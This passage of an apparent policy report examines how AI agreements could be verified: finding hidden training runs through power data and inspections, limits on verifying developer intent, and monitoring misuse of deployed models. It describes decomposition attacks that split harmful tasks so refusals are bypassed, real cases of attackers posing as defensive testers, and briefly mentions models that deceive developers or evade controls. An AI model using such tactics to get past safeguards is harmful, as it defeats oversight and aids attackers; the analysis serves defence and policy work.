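The smallest run needs the most inspections because it has the fewest sites to find. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A programme of that size could comfortably detect runs of 10^26 FLOP, but might miss one at the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the inspectors don't know the size of the sites, the number of inspections needed for a 10^25 run rises to about 40,000 a year, or 97,000 if half the visits fail to detect the hidden computing.

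By the same formula, hurrying wouldn't help a developer much in avoiding detection. Finishing in half the time takes about twice as many sites, so the same number of inspections per year has roughly the same chance of finding one.

These figures apply to a government that trusts its own country's meter readings. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, which no utility would notice.

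### What utilities have found

Utilities already look for unusual loads and have found some smaller than that of a 16-chip site. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police looking for cannabis growers the addresses of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025.

The closest match in size comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this supplied up to 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, began comparing the power entering each neighbourhood line with the total on customers' meters. Theft fell by more than 80%, which BC Hydro credits to its whole smart-meter programme, and theft was already falling when the comparisons began. Before smart meters, the utility was catching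 perhaps a tenth of the sites each year.

Nearly all of these cases involved theft or a household using as much power as a business, which gave the utility a reason to look. An AI site that paid a commercial bill would give the utility no such reason, unless a regulator asked for a search. BC Hydro's comparison detects only unpaid electricity, so it would also miss a site behind a host's meter. The cases therefore support Parshall's claim about sites on their own meters, but not the estimates for hidden ones.

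Other cases show how long illicit computing can persist. After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, its share of the world's Bitcoin computing fell to almost nothing in August and was back at 22% in September, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of underground mining. In Russia's Irkutsk region, the electricity retailer had filed 1,491 lawsuits over illegal mining by 2023, yet in 2025 it still suspected more than 8,000 sites. (Parshall says that AI wrote the paper's appendices, which supply most of the details of these cases.)

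Parshall also looked for the rhythm of training further up the grid, on power lines that serve whole neighbourhoods. The method worked in some tests, but even one false alarm per line per day would add up to about six million a month across the United States.

### Training spread over many small sites

A hidden run on 131 sites is only possible if the sites can train one model together. In ordinary training, chips exchange gradients constantly, so they must be in one building or a few with very fast connections. Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

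Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated training runs spread across sites too small for any current proposal to require their registration, and found that such runs could exceed every compute threshold now in law. The simulated runs are much larger than any published run of this kind. The largest Rahman found, for a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. Rahman considers the general finding robust, but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

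Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need thousands of sites, while Parshall estimates 131, or 298 if each site keeps to the draft treaty's limit on memory. Part of the gap arises because Parshall assumes connections ten times as fast. Parshall also changed how much efficiency the run loses as the number of copies grows. If Rahman's figures are closer to the truth, the run is harder to carry out and much easier to detect, because a random inspection is far more likely to reach one of its sites.

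A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The chips would all be in the register, so someone would have to combine the companies' customer records to detect this.

Mueller, a sceptic cited in the same review, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. According to the review, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Rahman is less pessimistic because spreading a run over many sites wastes some of the computing, so the developer needs more chips in total. A register that covers most chips makes the extra ones harder to acquire unnoticed.

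### Data centres on the seabed

Some people worry that a state could hide AI computing underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could work there. Power and cooling look manageable, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW the site would need, and seawater would remove the heat.

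Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 H100s, had an interruption about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning it. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and they failed at an eighth of the usual rate. But nobody could repair the ones that did fail, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A state could instead install many spare chips and connections, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays.

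The site would be hard to detect once it was running. Heat released at a depth of 35 metres would usually disperse before it warmed the surface by more than the natural variation. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, the same frequencies as ships and wind farms, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, usually inside the country's territorial waters.

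An undersea site would be easiest to find during construction. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track these ships. The capsules would probably come from a small number of large shipyards. Monitoring construction wouldn't reveal a site that a state had finished before the monitoring began. Teague and colleagues still think a state would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in.

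### Why the estimates differ

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Parshall describes ways to find a site with 16. They disagree less than it appears, because they make different assumptions about the verifier.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on satellites, which a state can use to observe a rival without permission. Parshall assumes a verifier with access to a whole country's electricity records and the right to inspect its businesses. A government has both within its own borders, but a rival would have to negotiate for them and then trust that the records were genuine.

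They also use electricity records differently. Koopmanschap and Barten look mainly at how much power a site draws and point out that millions of ordinary businesses use about as much as a site with 100 H100s. Parshall also considers the daily pattern of use, which rules out most of those businesses, and relies on inspections for the rest.

The estimates differ most in how they define success. For Koopmanschap and Barten, detection succeeds only if no site above the threshold stays unknown. Parshall requires a 95% chance of finding at least one site, reasoning that one discovered site can expose the rest of the run. That is much easier when a run has 131 sites than when it has one, because the verifier would have to check 95% of the possible hosts to have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden site. Checking that many is feasible for large sites, since fewer than a thousand places in the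 United States could hide one with 2,048 chips.

### People who would know

A hidden run also needs people, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres, and they don't include suppliers. A developer still needs people to install the chips, though automation may reduce the number of engineers it needs.

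It is unclear how many people a distributed run would need. Rahman expects a large workforce to buy, install and maintain equipment at hundreds of sites. Parshall estimates about one repair visit per 16-chip site per year, so one or two technicians could maintain 131 sites. Even then, each host would probably have to know about the run and keep it secret, and electricians and internet installers might notice something odd.

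Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states. The US financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate had passed by May 2026, would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of undeclared training runs. But a government can't easily protect informants inside a rival state's secret project, and the rival state would choose its staff for loyalty.

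Baker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for states that agree to cooperate. Each side would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the other side controls, where they could check whether the official declarations matched their own work. The visits would all be the same length so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

### What the search exposes

All these methods are forms of surveillance, inspection or informing, and none has the guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier can limit what it learns, though this is easier with some methods than with others.

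- **Compute accounting** requires information about a developer's workloads. A protected machine could do the comparison and release only whether the totals agree.
- **Chip registers** reveal who owns how much computing and where. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than the work itself, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register could leave out consumer graphics cards and small clusters, but a higher cut-off makes it easier to spread a run over unregistered sites.
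- **Satellites** see only the outside of buildings. They also see every building in the area, whoever owns it.
- **Electricity readings** can show when a home is occupied or a business is busy. Parshall's method needs only two numbers per customer, the average load and how flat it is, so a utility could calculate both itself and pass on only the suspicious accounts. It could leave out homes altogether. But such limits can slip. Court filings in a lawsuit against Sacramento's utility say that it lowered its flag from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023.
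- **Whistleblower interviews** could expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree on the questions beforehand and forbid employees to hand over models, data or code. Paying rewards only for reports that someone else can confirm would discourage false accusations.

Random inspections are the hardest to make less intrusive. Catching a run on 131 sites would take 5,300 visits, which would turn up about three of those sites. Nearly all the other visits would be to businesses with nothing to hide, although inspectors may need to see only whether a building contains AI servers, not what is on them. A government might get its own citizens to accept that, but the precedents between rival countries are far smaller. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year.

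## Why a developer's intent cannot be read from verified computation

Even a verifier who had found every chip and checked every training run wouldn't know what the developer meant to do with its models. If a developer says "We are building this model for drug discovery and do not plan to use it for weapons," verified computation can check only the part of the claim about the model itself, not the part about the developer's plans.

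### Two developers, one record

The argument has four steps.

1. The result of a training run depends on the starting weights, data, code, random numbers and the way the chips round. The developer's purpose isn't among these inputs.
2. Two developers with opposite aims can therefore choose the same inputs. On a reproducible system they get the same weights and the same logs, apart from details like serial numbers that have nothing to do with the aim.
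3. Any test that takes only those files as input gives the same answer for both developers. If it clears one, it clears the other.
4. A zero-knowledge proof establishes a fact about the same files, so it can't separate the two developers either.

The argument can also be put in terms of probability. A verifier who starts with some suspicion should update it by the rule

odds after = odds before × P(record | harmful aim) / P(record | harmless aim).

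If both aims are equally likely to produce the record, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Further proofs about the same record do not change them either, because each one multiplies the odds by 1 again.

Two companies could each train a model to find flaws in software, starting from the same open model and the same public collection of known flaws and fixes. Both reward the model with one point whenever it writes an input that crashes a program or makes it leak memory. Each could prove that it used 10^24 FLOP, that its data came from the agreed collection, and that the model found 71% of the flaws in a test. These proofs would not show that the first company reports the flaws it finds to the software's makers, while the second keeps them so it can break into hospitals.

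Even a working attack doesn't distinguish them. The researcher who found the Zcash flaw built one too, but ran it only on a private network. The overlap is one reason why companies keep building such models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects the same AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic.)

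People normally judge a developer's purpose from context, such as who its customers are, what its managers write to each other, and whether it employs anyone to report flaws. Privacy-preserving methods deliberately exclude this context, since a good proof reveals only one agreed fact. A verifier who relies on them may therefore know a training run's compute to within a few percent but know less about its purpose than someone who has read the company's job advertisements.

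### Aims that leave traces

The argument depends on both developers making the same choices, but some aims require different ones. An attacker who wants to break into one country's power stations may need data about the equipment those stations use. The table lists four choices a verifier could look for in a committed record.

| Choice in the record | Harmful aim it suggests | Innocent explanation |
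|---|---|---|
| Data about one country's power equipment | Attacking that country's grid | The grid's owner is the customer |
| Reward for avoiding detection by security software | Breaking in unnoticed | Testing the security software |
| No reward for writing a fix | Keeping the flaws | A separate model writes the fixes |
| Hidden instruction to leave one supplier's flaws unreported | Saving those flaws for later use | The supplier has asked for private reports |

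Traces such as a reward for avoiding detection are evidence of a developer's intent, but not proof. Suppose a verifier thinks that one developer in 100 has a harmful aim, and that an attacker is 20 times as likely as a defender to use such a reward. Finding the reward would raise the probability of a harmful aim from 1% to about 17%, which would justify asking the developer questions but not accusing it.

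A published standard makes traces easier to interpret, because the verifier can check the record against it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar plan for when AI can dramatically speed up research. The company would keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, training data or methods that conflict with the public "constitution" that defines how its models should behave. Anthropic would be checking itself under this plan, but in principle an outside verifier could agree with the company on the search program, run it on committed logs inside a protected machine, and receive only a list of departures from the standard.

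The search would miss instructions that the developer kept out of the logs, and some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who holds the weights. More simply, a patient attacker can train a general flaw-finding model under full verification and add the harmful specialisation afterwards. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in 29 hours. That is far less computing than any method for finding hidden chips can detect. Traces therefore reveal aims that are specific, compute-intensive or carelessly pursued.

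### What arms inspectors check instead

Arms control has dealt with ambiguous technology for decades, mostly by writing rules about something other than purpose.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 leaves enrichment legal, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks the material. Under the agency's standard agreement, inspectors look for material that has gone from peaceful use to weapons "or for purposes unknown". They count 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. Inspectors can treat a state's failure to account for that much plutonium as a problem without showing that the state wanted a bomb.

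Compute accounting borrows from nuclear material accounting, but it cannot detect misuse in the same way. Plutonium has to leave the civilian fuel cycle before anyone can put it in a weapon, and inspectors can notice that it is missing. A flaw-finding model can be used for defense or attack in the same building and on the same chips, sometimes with only the prompt changed, so nothing goes missing for inspectors to notice.

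Under the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The criterion therefore covers poisons invented after the treaty was written. The requirement on type and quantity gives inspectors something to measure. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. If a factory makes 200 tonnes of it but has ink customers for only 40, the operator has to explain the other 160. For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, the treaty sets a flat limit of one tonne per state.

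An AI rule could copy the second condition. If a developer says it is building a model for drug discovery, but 30% of its committed training data is software exploits, the data don't fit the purpose, and a proof could show this without revealing any documents. The test works only when the declared purpose is narrow, because almost any dataset is consistent with "a general-purpose assistant", which is how most frontier developers would describe their models.

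The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a large weapons programme behind civilian research institutes, which the Russian government acknowledged only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. A rule about purpose may still have value as a norm, but this one gave other states little means of discovering the Soviet programme.

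### When military and civilian uses look alike

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) treat the two complaints in the American objection as separate obstacles. First, inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military use is harder to tell from its civilian use. Second, they may see more unrelated secrets when the armed forces and the economy use the technology more widely. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found four patterns.

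| Military use | Technology has few uses | Technology has many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with several ways to verify | Warships, aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

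Their missile case suggests that the two uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. Over the following years the missiles moved into isolated underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on their pads. By the arms talks of the 1970s, American analysts could distinguish them from above, a change owing little to better satellites, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

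A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a ban on anti-satellite weapons should cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said it would never use the Shuttle to sabotage satellites but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it, and three rounds of talks ended without an agreement.

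Vaynman and Volpe expect the same outcome for AI, since military systems will look like civilian ones and both will be widespread. This is an extrapolation, because their 24 cases leave out technologies that only enable or support weapons, a category that includes much of AI. They also assume that closer checking means revealing more. A zero-knowledge proof or a protected machine weakens that link. If such tools work between rivals, they could move AI from the bottom right of the table towards the bottom left, where states accept intensive checks because the checks reveal little else. But they would not help inspectors distinguish a defensive flaw-finder from an offensive one, so a treaty would still need a rule about something other than purpose.

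### Substitutes for reading intent

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. A rule might forbid anyone to run a flaw-finding model against a computer without its owner's permission. Enforcing that rule doesn't require knowing why the developer built the model, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. Some conduct, such as rewarding a model for avoiding detection, happens earlier and appears in the training record. A ban on that conduct would also cover honest companies testing security software, which would have to apply for an exemption.

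A verifier can hold a developer to limits the developer declared in advance. Before training, the developer commits to its data sources, reward code, total compute and intended customers, and later proves that the run stayed within those limits. It then has to explain any departure. But the developer writes the plan, and a developer with something to hide will write a broad one. Honest researchers also change direction often, so a verifier who treated every amendment as a warning would soon stop paying attention to amendments.

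Interviews supply some of the missing context. Baker and colleagues note that inconsistent answers may reveal violations, but that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detection might help, though a government could abuse it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic and expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. Even if they are, intent seems hard to verify this way, because a hidden purpose may be known to only a handful of people, whereas a hidden data centre needs technicians who know that it exists. Hundreds of engineers could therefore tell an interviewer sincerely that they are working on defence.

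A party's refusal to answer can count against it. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

Document access goes further. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a team from METR access like that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Days later, METR published a review done on older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

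METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, a more factual question than intent. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Emails about a developer's motives would probably be at least as hard to interpret.

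*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection is the strongest, since a company whose plans had changed for the worse would be the most likely to withdraw access. Amodei has since proposed a law on embedded evaluators that could take that choice away from the companies, though it wouldn't by itself increase the number of evaluators or weaken their social ties to the companies.

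Whistleblowers can report things that outsiders didn't think to ask about. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report suspected breaches anonymously, including to at least one person who doesn't answer to the official in charge of the policy, and provides for quarterly updates to the board. It also rules out contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the internal channel is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who objects to a change made by the proper procedure has no breach to report.

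Courts routinely judge intent using compelled documents and sworn testimony, which a proof leaves out. A legislature can also avoid the question through strict liability, which makes a developer pay for certain harms whatever it intended. Some new laws make it easier to compare a developer's plans with its conduct. Anthropic (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as beginning to require developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks. But liability mostly comes after the harm, and it can't deter a company that expects to be bankrupt by then. Rival states have no court that either would trust with its intelligence files.

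### Plans that change

All these substitutes depend on evidence of an aim that somebody already has, and a plan that a developer will form next year has left no emails or witnesses. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about treaties for sharing AI knowledge or chips. They argue that better verification tools would help a little, but the sender would still have to decide whether it can tolerate the risk that the receiver later uses what it was given against the sender.

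A developer can also change a promise it made sincerely, as Anthropic did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

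Anthropic gave several reasons, mainly that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

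Anthropic also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that newer models come out before the trials finish. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to achieve, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently out of reach. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but preferred to change the policy openly.

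These are serious reasons, and the company published them. But even if an ideal lie detector might have shown in 2024 that everyone at Anthropic meant to keep the promise, a verifier could not have used that result to predict whether the company would still keep it in 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. By July 2026 the company had issued four more versions.

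On 30 November, nine months after the company dropped the commitment, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from safety researchers and that the share price rose. An outsider can read the delay as conscience, public relations or both. A verifier with meters and taps at the company's data centres could look for signs of a large training run before January, but the readings would not show why the company delayed.

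Verification may still make such promises easier to keep. Version 3.0 retained some commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay its own work if it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The delay would last until Anthropic matches their standard. Checks on what those rivals are doing could supply part of that evidence. They wouldn't reveal any company's intent, but they would weaken the main reason Anthropic gave for refusing to bind itself alone.

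## Why verification stops short of downstream use

The last of the seven claims, "Nobody is using our model to break into computer networks", is about what other people do. Suppose a model writes, "Please send payment for invoice 4471 to our new bank account by Friday." A proof can tie that sentence to one committed set of weights. The message is routine if it comes from a supplier that has changed banks, but it is attempted theft if it comes from a fraudster. The model, prompt and output may be identical in both cases, because the difference arises after the text leaves the system.

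A provider can sometimes monitor how people use its model, even though it can't prove anything about the results. How much it sees depends on whether people download the model or send prompts to it, and on whether the provider can read those prompts.

### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fingerprint the file and test it, but the developer receives none of the prompts that people later give the model, which makes its use harder to see. Retraining a copy to remove its safeguards changes the fingerprint, but the copy's owner doesn't have to show it to anyone. In *Beyond Training*, a review of checks on models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that no shared system exists for monitoring a model that runs on someone's own computer.

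The best open models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap for Kimi was only 64 days when its weights came out in November, but the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete.

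Both figures leave out unreleased models, and a general index may be a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. Still, they suggest that when a provider blocks some use of its best model, a determined user may need to wait only a few months for a comparable model that nobody monitors.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a middle course using their proposed tamper-proof chips. A developer could send out encrypted weights that only approved chips can decrypt, and only with agreed safeguards running. Customers could use the model privately but couldn't copy or alter it. The chips could not bring back weights that a developer has already published.

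### What a provider can learn from conversations

With a hosted model, the provider receives every prompt and can look for misuse. Reading millions of private conversations would be intrusive and slow, so Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
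2. A program groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A model checks the descriptions for remaining private details and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio lets Anthropic's analysts see that many people asked for help with tax forms, for example, but not what any of them earned. In a sample of a million conversations, the most common use was building web and mobile apps, at over 10%. Clio also exposed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. Clio also revealed errors in the company's automatic misuse filters, which had, for example, missed some harmful material in translation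 requests and flagged harmless conversations about role-playing games.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on a minimum group size, with no mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. The minimum size also makes Clio better at finding widespread abuse than at finding a single person planning an attack. Because Anthropic holds the conversations and runs the analysis, outsiders must trust it to report the results accurately. An auditor could ask the company to run Clio inside a protected machine on committed logs, but that would not show whether the logs included every conversation.

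### When the provider cannot read the prompts

Private inference services encrypt each prompt so that only an attested enclave can read it. This rules out a usage-analysis system like Clio if the provider has to see the conversations to run it. A provider that can show it doesn't know what its users write can therefore say less about what they do with the model.

Ansari thinks that monitoring individual prompts resembles surveillance of private communications more than financial reporting, and that the law is unsettled on whether existing privacy rules permit enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

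Gloria Z argues that users can have both privacy and safety. She proposes putting the monitoring inside the enclave, where a classifier would check every prompt. If it flagged one, a second private system would decide what to do, and no employee would read the conversation. The service would publish only summary records, such as how much computing it used. Users could prove they are old enough with a zero-knowledge proof from an outside identity checker, so the service would never learn who they are.

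The difficulty comes when the second system finds what looks like a real attack plan and someone outside has to be told. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes that everything derived from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, stay confidential unless the service first records exactly what it will disclose, to whom and why. The affected user can inspect that record. This would prevent secret surveillance, but it could warn a criminal that the provider has contacted the police. Someone still has to decide which reasons justify a disclosure.

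Attestation shows that the classifier ran, but not that its output was correct. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of every million conversations, it will flag about 1,000, and at most about one of those will be dangerous. Staff at an ordinary service could read them all. A private service must either rely on another model to find the dangerous one or let staff read about 1,000 harmless conversations. Users also need to inspect the classifier to be sure it isn't being used to spy on them, but an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it until one got through.

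Companies that keep no records may also have to defend that choice. In December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its AI did and what people told it to do. The guidance also has prosecutors assess how companies justify zero data retention, in which the AI provider doesn't store prompts or answers (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The guidance creates no new legal duty to keep records, but a hospital that chose zero data retention to protect its patients might now have to explain why it can't reconstruct a mistake.

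### Harmless requests that add up to misuse

Even a provider that reads every prompt may see nothing wrong with any of them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this by pairing a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. The weaker model broke a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, put those to the capable model, and used the answers to complete the task. When the task was to write code with security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than 3% alone. The method doesn't depend on these two models, which are now long out of date.

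Monitors that follow a whole conversation do better than those that judge one request at a time. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting a harmful task into smaller requests got past GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A small model that checked the accumulated requests after each new one stopped 93% of these attacks. But this kind of monitor has to see all the requests, and a user can spread them over several accounts or companies and give the most revealing one to a model on their own computer.

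Providers have since reported real cases:

- In October 2025, OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT had refused. They asked instead for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and could be assembled into malware.
- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group had split the operation into small tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.
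- In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models. Many of the prompts looked ordinary, and the scale and repetition gave them away.

These reports cover only the misuse that the companies detected, so they don't show how common it is, but they show why checking outputs one by one isn't enough. In all three cases, a zero-knowledge proof for each answer would have been valid, and so would a certificate that the model refused the full request in a test.

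### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety can't be judged from the model alone. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, with nothing in the request to distinguish them. The harmful part is often a link or an attachment added later. In their view, trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build such a computer. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong elsewhere, for example in email filters and web browsers, and that evaluators should measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do.

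The argument is strong for emails and ordinary code, where harmful and harmless uses need the same output, but weaker where specialist knowledge is the main obstacle to causing harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, and their other abilities barely suffered. This protection stays with the weights when they are downloaded. However, the models were small, and they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

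Critics can also object that the essay is mainly about misuse. A model that deceives its developer or evades its controls can be dangerous even if every user means well, and an email filter would not help with that.

No proof could establish that a model is safe, but an evaluator could certify a narrower claim, such as that the model scores no better than chance on a given set of questions about one kind of harm, even after a given amount of retraining. Such a claim doesn't predict what users will do, but it puts an upper bound on how much the model can help them cause that harm. These claims are most useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't intervene after release.

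### Checks that vendors sell today

Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use, and finds that commercial products already exist for 15 of them. The table shows some of the 20, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026.

| Check | Who offers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | All four | What the answer was for |
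| Identifying customers and tracing requests | All four | Who is behind a false account |
| Filtering outputs | All four, in different ways | Harmless pieces of a harmful task |
| Signing the model's reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | What the tool then did |
| Attested inference | None in their main model services | What happens to an answer afterwards |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | None | What happens to an answer afterwards |

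The commercial checks mostly help a provider control its customers, and few help an outsider check the provider. The signatures, for example, let Anthropic or Google confirm that reasoning sent back by a customer came from its own model, but they don't give a third party independent evidence.

Ansari also rates each check against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately capable one and three against one with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, because the state doesn't need the platform where the meters and filters are. Ansari made these ratings alone. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the checks were for use and agreed with Ansari on five.

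The review considers zero-knowledge proofs far too expensive for frontier models, a judgment that FlashProve has partly overtaken since.

Customers can verify very little on their own. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defences for people who rent models, including checks that a provider runs the right model and bills honestly. A customer can carry out only one of those checks without the provider's help. This test, by Gao and colleagues, compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes to the model. If the weights are secret, the customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. Neither comparison shows whether the provider has billed correctly for reasoning the customer never sees.

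### Two million planted secrets

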